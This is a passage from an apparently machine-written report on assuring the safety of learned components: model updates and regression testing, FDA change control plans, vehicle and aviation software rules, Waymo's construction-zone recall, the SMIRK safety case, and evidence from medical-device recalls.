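Next, the testers replay the incident recordings. Version 3.3 must find the signs that 3.2 missed, but success is weak evidence if the developers trained on those recordings, since the network may have memorised them. The testers therefore also need variants that the developers have never seen, with the sun at other angles, signs at other junctions, and different amounts of fading and dirt. The verification data must permanently exclude any incident recording used for training.

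The team then runs the full regression set, a standing collection of cases used to test every new version. It should contain past incidents, ordinary driving, each listed rare condition, and the attacks that the old version resisted. The attacks belong there because an update can also lose robustness, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes. Forbidding all negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, would block every update. A workable rule might instead allow none on past incidents, set a limit for each situation, and require a person to review every flip that could lead to a recorded hazard.

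The test set becomes less reliable as developers reuse it. If they try 20 candidates on it and keep the best, some of that candidate's lead is luck. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes an acceptance gate to block such false improvements. A simpler precaution is to hold back part of the set for the final candidate and to replace that part regularly.

In shadow running, the new version processes live data in the car while the old one keeps control. The team records every case where the two disagree. Only those cases need labelling to compare the versions, because when both give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong. In the 10,000-case example, labelling as few as 500 cases would establish which version is better. To estimate how often each version is wrong, the team also has to label a random sample of the cases where the versions agree.

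Shadow running works better for a detector than for a planner, because a new detector receives the same images whether or not it has control. If a new planner would have slowed down three seconds ago and the vehicle did not, the planner is from then on being tested in situations it would not have got into.

After that, the company releases the new version in stages. If 40 cars each pass 50 different stop signs a day, a day and a half without a miss supports a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. The company can then move to 400 cars, and later to the whole fleet. It should write down beforehand what would halt the release, because a manager with a launch date to meet may explain away the first missed sign.

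Each car also keeps the old version so that the company can switch back. The detector, its settings, the monitor thresholds and the map format have to switch together, because an old detector with a new cut-off is a third version that nobody has tested. After an incident, the old version still has the defect that led to the suspension, so the company must also restore the restriction when it switches back.

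Once the new version has run for an agreed time, the team removes the old one from the cars and archives it with its records. The lineage record for version 3.3 includes its predecessor (3.2), the reason for the change, and the flips that somebody accepted.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer of medical software would normally have to apply again for any change that could significantly affect safety. With a predetermined change control plan, it asks the FDA to approve certain future changes along with the original device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August of that year. It recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 version of the same title, which explains them as follows:

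- The description of modifications lists each planned change, preferably only a few, and says whether people or software will carry it out and whether it will apply to every device or only to some sites.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

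For software that flags suspected strokes, a plan might cover retraining on more scans from the same kind of patient, accepting scans from another make of machine, adding the patient's age as an input, or improving performance for a group of patients within the approved population. The device must keep its intended use, so the plan could not cover adding tumour detection. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan is not general permission to swap in any model.

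The guidance is not binding, but an approved plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from its approved plan generally makes its device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize such devices. If a retrained model fails the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the result and leave the old model in place, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026).

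Approving a plan of this kind means approving a training procedure before the models exist. The same procedure can produce a good model on one run and a poor one on the next, and *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* points out that neither the FDA nor the EU AI Act explicitly requires manufacturers to establish how often the result is poor. A manufacturer could find out by retraining several times with different random seeds. Generative devices raise another problem, because developers may use one language model to grade another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on these plans sets no thresholds for validating the grading model, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update it selected.

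Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found them for 28 of 168 devices in 2024, or 16.7%. The two studies evidently counted devices differently, and their results are hard to reconcile, but in both, more than four in five devices had no plan.

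Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications in the public documents for 90% of the 43 plans, a protocol for 83%, a way to notify users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. The FDA may have seen more than the public did, but a hospital can't always find out how its software might change. One of the better-known plans covers an Apple Watch feature that looks for irregular heart rhythms. According to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, that plan has a list of modifications that limits what may change and a protocol for testing them.

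The EU AI Act contains a similar exception. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance. It also notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

### One replacement under such a plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 when those are missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

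Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software identified, rose from 41.0% to 44.6% in version 2. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients. Together, these figures mean that version 2 fixed eight errors and made two new ones. The article doesn't list the two new errors, although a doctor would probably want to know which patients they affected.

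The team also reports a p-value of 1.00, which looks odd for a split of eight to two. The test probably compared how often each version gave a positive answer, which was 63 times for both. A test of how often each was right would give a p-value of about 0.11. That is still too high to show a significant improvement, and the team doesn't claim one.

The claim is only that version 2 is not meaningfully worse than version 1, and the plan set a lenient test for this, allowing sensitivity to fall by up to 10 percentage points. Version 1 found only 41% of the patients with the disease, so version 2 could in principle have found about a quarter fewer and still passed. However, the data made a loss of more than about one point unlikely, so version 2 would have passed a much stricter test.

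A margin like this becomes dangerous if each version is compared only with the one before it, because three updates could then lose almost 30 points in total without any of them failing. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues avoided this by comparing version 2 with the version the FDA had authorised, and later updates should be compared with that version too.

### Software updates in cars and aircraft

UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, covers software updates in road vehicles. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for the system it uses to manage updates. Before each update, it must assess whether the change affects anything the authorities approved. If so, it must apply to them again, usually for an extension of the approval. An identification number links the approved functions to the software in the vehicle. The manufacturer must also tell owners about the update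 and make sure a failed or interrupted installation leaves the vehicle with its previous software or in a safe state.

That last rule, the rollback requirement, concerns installation, so it doesn't apply if the new detector installs correctly but then misses stop signs. The regulation treats new weights like any other software and sets no limit on negative flips, so evidence about the new model's behaviour has to come from the safety case. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, so it didn't govern Waymo's updates there.

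Aviation is stricter about what may change in service. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that, under EASA's guidance, changing the computer that runs the model or the development environment requires an impact analysis. The earlier certification does not carry over automatically, even if the weights are identical. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will focus its first approvals on what it calls "learned" models, which stay fixed after training, rather than "learning" models, which keep adapting in use. One early case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who may ignore the suggestions.

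Of these approaches, the FDA's suits frequent retraining best, because a regulator examines the acceptance criteria before anyone knows which model must meet them. Neither the vehicle regulation nor the aviation guidance offers a comparable route for a series of planned retrainings.

### What would have justified the return to the freeways?

Waymo began installing its remedy on 16 June 2026 and began returning its cars to freeways nine days later. Its recall report to NHTSA describes what the new software does better but gives no test counts or acceptance threshold. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company tested too little or tested the wrong things.

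Suppose the target had been fewer than 1 wrongful entry in 1,000 encounters with freeway construction zones (an illustrative figure, not Waymo's criterion). By the formula for trials without a failure, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 representative encounters with no wrongful entry. With one entry, it would take about 4,700. Collecting 3,000 in nine days would have required about 333 encounters a day, with specialists behind the wheel to prevent any real entry.

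Making the encounters representative is the hard part, because a closure that one car handles wrongly will probably cause the next car to fail too. If the 3,000 encounters had been 30 passes at each of 100 closures, and results at the same closure had a correlation of 0.5, they would have been equivalent to about 194 independent encounters. They would then support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, rather than below 0.1%.

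The tests would also have had to cover open freeways, because the new software slows the car when it may be in a construction zone. A car that slows for a few stray cones in fast traffic could be hit from behind. A count of closed-lane entries would not include these negative flips, where the new software makes an error that the old software did not.

Even the target of 1 in 1,000 may be too lax. If Waymo's cars passed 275 construction zones a day that autumn, the eleven entries in 40 days amounted to a rate of 1 in 1,000, and California still banned the cars. At that level of traffic, one entry a year would be a rate of 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate by counting would take 300,000 encounters without an entry, or about three years of driving. A second safeguard is a quicker way to reach that rate. If a live list of closures from the road authorities stopped 99 of every 100 entries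 that the software would otherwise make, and its gaps were unrelated to the software's mistakes, the software itself would need to achieve only 1 in 1,000.

### Fast updates or slow ones?

The case for approving a replacement quickly is that delay keeps a known defect in service to guard against defects the new version may not have. In the example with 10,000 cases, a company that handles that many a day allows 100 more errors for each day it waits. Frequent updates are also smaller, so engineers have fewer changes to search through when something goes wrong.

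The argument for delaying an update is that each one makes earlier safety evidence less applicable. Miles driven with the old version count as evidence for the new one only to the extent that the company can justify believing the new version is no less safe. Zhao and colleagues calculated that even a small doubt about this adds many millions of miles to the driving needed to demonstrate safety. A company that updates its cars every month may be making them steadily safer, but it will have trouble proving it.

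Choosing between a quick repair and longer testing is hardest when the old version has to keep running in the meantime. If attackers have found a picture that makes cars brake on motorways, and the cars can't avoid it, a quick, imperfect repair may be better than a month of tests. If the company can switch off the affected function, there is much less reason to hurry, because doing so removes the known hazard.

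Waymo was in that position in June, with its cars already off the freeways. A longer wait would have sent some passengers back to human drivers, but on the earlier assumption of a million freeway miles a week, 40 more days would have added at most about 0.03 expected deaths. That risk is small compared with the benefit of a few thousand supervised encounters with construction zones, which might have exposed the remaining fault before the cars went back among road workers.

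## Is there evidence that these lifecycles make systems safer?

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again even though the company had a safety case, a recall process and a finished remedy. One such failure doesn't prove that assurance work is useless. It helps to ask separately whether engineers can follow a lifecycle, whether it finds problems, and whether it reduces harm to people. Published applications show that engineers can follow one and that it finds some problems, but there is much less evidence that it reduces harm.

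### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can inspect

Few complete safety cases for learned components are public. One is for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians, which Swedish researchers and engineering firms built so that they could publish the code, the data and the whole safety argument. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) believe that their safety case is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its designers, although the designers gave them a workshop.

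SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. A radar finds an object ahead and calculates the time to a collision. If that is under four seconds, a YOLO detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then checks whether the detected object resembles the training data. This anomaly filter is meant to prevent "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something that isn't a person. If the detection passes this filter and a few simple rules of physical plausibility, the car brakes at full force.

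The team limited the operating domain to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The safety case still needed all 34 of the documents, data sets and other items that AMLAS listed at the time.

The images came from 4,928 scripted scenes with eight simulated people and 100 scenes with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The team used different simulated people in the development, internal test and verification data to prevent leakage. Engineers from a firm that had not developed the model led the final tests, which used 208,884 images.

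| Requirement | Detector alone | With the anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21%: fails | 0.015% |
| No more than one miss in at least 99% of five-image sequences within 80 m | 99.9% | 97.7%: fails |

Borg and colleagues report that the complete component met every requirement. But for the five-image sequences, they compare their results with a limit of 97%, while the requirement is 99%. One of the figures may be a misprint, but the component fails the requirement as written.

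To test the whole system, the team used pairwise testing to reduce 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, and 324 combinations to 13 scenarios with a shape. They then repeated all 38 scenarios with the numerical values varied at random by up to 10%. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. In two of the original 25 scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian, once at almost its full speed of 16 metres a second, because the person started 20 metres away and ran towards the car. Both count as passes because the requirement is only that the car starts braking when a collision is imminent.

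### The road worker in the verification data

Within 80 metres, the anomaly filter removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, about nine for every false detection removed. Some loss of this kind is defensible because the team assumed in its hazard analysis that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but can do nothing about ghost braking.

The misses were very unevenly spread, however. The published results place 2,546 of the 2,762 among adult men, and the only man in the verification data was a construction worker. The filter added 203 misses for the child and 13 for the woman. Nobody in the development data wore work clothes, so the filter was probably working as its designers intended by rejecting something unlike its training data.

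All the added misses were within 50 metres. If the worker appeared in about a third of the images at that range, as the design of the scenes implies, the component missed him in roughly 8% of those images. That exceeds the 7% limit, and a separate requirement is that the component identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single wrong rejection could cancel the braking altogether. The car braked in all eight system tests with the worker, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

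The team's log of erroneous behaviour covers half-hidden pedestrians, distant children and objects closer than 10 metres, but not the worker. By following the process, the team had obtained the evidence, broken down by type of pedestrian, but they apparently didn't notice what it meant.

A formal inspection of SMIRK's requirements identified two missing ones, on the size and appearance of pedestrians. Tests also showed that the filter was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off within 10 metres. But ordinary testing might have found the same faults, and no second team built SMIRK without AMLAS for comparison.

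The simulator limits all of these results. It contains only what someone has scripted, so the detector has encountered almost nothing that it could mistake for a person. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and the shapes had a cruder one, which may have made the shapes easier to handle than real objects. The team also left deliberate attacks out of scope. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most traces of who had contributed what, whereas in a real safety case somebody has to answer for each piece of evidence.

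### Other applications of AMLAS

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. They defined four hazardous decisions, such as leaving a patient with very low blood pressure almost untreated, and retrained the program with a penalty for each. At 984,269 points in old intensive-care records, doctors had made one of these decisions 21,489 times. The original program would have done so 20,079 times and the retrained one 18,929 times, 12% less often than the doctors. The original program had already achieved slightly more than half of that reduction without the penalties.

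This shows that engineers can turn a clinical hazard into a constraint on a model. It is weak evidence of safer treatment, because the figures come from the records used for training and no patient was treated on the model's advice. Some of the "hazardous" decisions may also have been reasonable. Doctors left very low blood pressure almost untreated in 54% of cases, and tended to do so when the patient was otherwise less ill.

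In aerospace, Paterson and colleagues describe a full application to a satellite system that raises wildfire alerts. The two hazards are missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. In medicine, Jia, Verrill and colleagues base *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (2025) on the premise that a regulator's approval gives confidence in how a product was developed, but the way a hospital uses it can create new hazards.

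The sepsis, wildfire and prostate studies each have at least one AMLAS designer as a co-author, so SMIRK is the only one of the four studies by an outside team. Paterson and colleagues, who designed AMLAS, claim only "some evidence of applicability", mostly for supervised learning, and expect their current case studies to yield qualitative insights.

Their main lesson is that AMLAS needs a wider safety process around it, which is hard to provide in hospitals, where people rarely define the boundaries between systems and services. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* likewise objects that methods of this type concentrate on the AI function and do not fully address how doctors and software make a diagnosis together. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, add that the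 evidence AMLAS requires takes a lot of work to produce, with few tools to help.

### Do fewer people get hurt?

None of these applications compares harm from systems built with a lifecycle to harm from similar systems built without one, and Paterson and colleagues cite no such comparison for AMLAS. These sources therefore provide no controlled evidence that following AMLAS reduces injuries.

Good results from a product don't show whether its safety lifecycle made it safer. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) announced the findings of a study of AI in everyday use in English pathology laboratories. Clare Verrill, who led the study, also co-wrote the prostate safety case. The study is useful evidence about the software, but it can't separate the effect of the safety case from the effect of a good model and careful pathologists.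 Waymo's low rate of injury crashes on city streets has the same limitation, since nobody has run an equivalent fleet without the safety work.

A proper comparison would also have to be large. Suppose 5% of AI medical devices develop a problem serious enough for a recall, and a better lifecycle would halve this. Researchers would need about 900 devices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. By mid-2024, the FDA had authorised only about 900 AI devices in total. Deaths are far rarer than recalls, so a study of deaths would have to be larger still.

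### What recalls of medical devices can show

Without such a trial, researchers have looked for patterns in recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall records up to November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled. These 60 devices had 182 recall events, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share reported for all devices that took the same regulatory route.

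Clinical validation means testing a device on patients or their data, in a prospective trial or on existing records. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the year and the medical specialty (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This seems to support testing before release, which is one important part of a lifecycle.

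A later study weakens this evidence. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Before adjustment, devices with a clinical study again had a lower recall rate, at 2.6% compared with 7.8% for those without. But the rate was also much higher for products that combine software with hardware (12.1%) than for software on its own (2.1%). Most of the gap between devices with and without a clinical study disappeared after statistical adjustment for this and other differences. For a typical radiology product with hardware, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without, and the uncertainty around each estimate was much larger than the difference between them.

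Ren and colleagues describe missing information about clinical studies as one of the most significant factors. They estimate a hazard 1.39 times as high when this information is missing, but the 95% interval, from 0.84 to 3.52, is also consistent with no effect or a slightly protective one. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may explain much of the disagreement.

The papers provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports the same 43 recalls that Ren and colleagues analysed, and *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool for predicting recalls, was trained on data that Lee and colleagues collected. Both datasets start from the FDA's list of AI devices. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers from Lee and colleagues.

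Recall counts are also hard to interpret, because a recall requires both a fault and somebody who finds it. Suppose 10% of one company's devices develop a dangerous fault and the company finds nine in ten of these, while 20% of a rival's devices do and the rival finds only two in ten. The first company recalls 9% of its devices and the rival recalls 4%, but 16% of the rival's devices still have an undetected fault, compared with 1% of the first company's. A lifecycle with good monitoring could therefore raise the number of recalls while making patients safer.

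The same ambiguity affects the finding that publicly listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press for early launches, but large companies may also have more devices in use and more people looking for faults in them.

Recall counts are also an imperfect measure of safety. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate event, so one problem could appear several times. They excluded software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, although an update is the natural way to repair a learned component. A recall may also concern a minor defect that never hurt anyone.

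### Arguments written to reach a known conclusion

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), partly blamed the aircraft's safety case. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe, and had treated the document as a way of confirming this. They missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct.

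Safety cases for learned components can have the same failing. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes draw up the safety argument to document decisions they have already made. If the 99% in SMIRK's requirement is the correct figure, the verdict that the component passed may be a small example of this.

Independent review is the usual remedy, but the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case approved it without checking it properly. SMIRK's testers were also independent of its developers. Reviewers need time to reread the evidence and a reason to want to find faults in it.

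Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for faults part of the argument. Its tree of claims and evidence also contains "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. Engineers must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They also write side claims to justify each step of the reasoning, for example that simulator results also hold on the road.

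For SMIRK, the claim might be that the anomaly filter doesn't reject real pedestrians, and a defeater might be that it rejects people in unfamiliar clothes. Anyone answering that defeater would have had to look up the misses for each figure, and would have found the road worker. The method depends on somebody thinking of the defeater, however. Chen and colleagues, who favour Assurance 2.0, list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among its unsolved problems. They propose a checklist with which engineers consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment at each stage, from requirements through testing to operation. It may well help engineers ask better questions, but no checklist can guarantee a complete set.

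### False precision and paperwork

Some researchers want to quantify how confident a reader should be in a whole safety case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed techniques for doing this in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that the techniques could give implausible results and that supporters mostly offered worked examples instead of experiments.

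An overall confidence score can hide an untested claim. Suppose that a safety case has 20 essential claims, and that engineers are 99% sure of 19 but have no evidence for the last, which is that the car brakes for people in work clothes. If the last claim is scored as zero, the average is 94% and the product is zero. Stating that nobody has tested the claim is more useful than either figure, and neither figure accounts for hazards missing from the safety case. Measured failure rates don't have this problem, because they are based on counted trials. Assurance 2.0 also allows probabilities, so it reduces the problem only if readers look at the open defeaters before the total.

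Drew Rae and David Provan make a broader criticism in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019). They argue that an organisation can do a lot of "safety work" (audits, meetings, reports and other activities done in the name of safety) without making the actual job any less dangerous. If so, a large safety case may do harm by taking up the time of people who could have found the next fault. SMIRK needed 34 items for one pedestrian on an empty road, and a robotaxi in a city would need far more.

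The best argument for these lifecycles is that some of their activities change the product. SMIRK's inspection led to new requirements, and its close-range tests led to a change in how the filter works. A company could check its own process by recording which activities changed the design, the operating domain or the decision to release. If an activity has changed nothing in several years, the company could reasonably shorten it, although an occasional search for a rare hazard may still be justified even if it finds nothing.

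### Keeping the argument up to date

Current practice makes all of these criticisms harder to answer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, finds that published work tends to deal with isolated parts of the problem and that teams use terms inconsistently. Two teams may mean substantially different things by a "robustness claim", so a regulator can't easily compare their claims.

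The review proposes a chain of three tools. The first would help developers build a safety case and update it with each round of test results and operating data. The second would let a government body or an accredited third party check whether the evidence is genuine and complete. The third would store approved versions so that auditors can trace what changed. The review tries out its approach on a system for evaluating government tenders, a very different setting from a car or a hospital ward.

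Linking a safety case to live data would address part of the Nimrod criticism, because a claim would lose its support as soon as the data contradicted it. But the link covers only what someone chose to measure, and collision reports would not have shown Waymo's vehicles entering closed lanes in the autumn. Even with the right data, someone has to be willing to reopen the analysis, as the prostate team did after its software entered clinical use.
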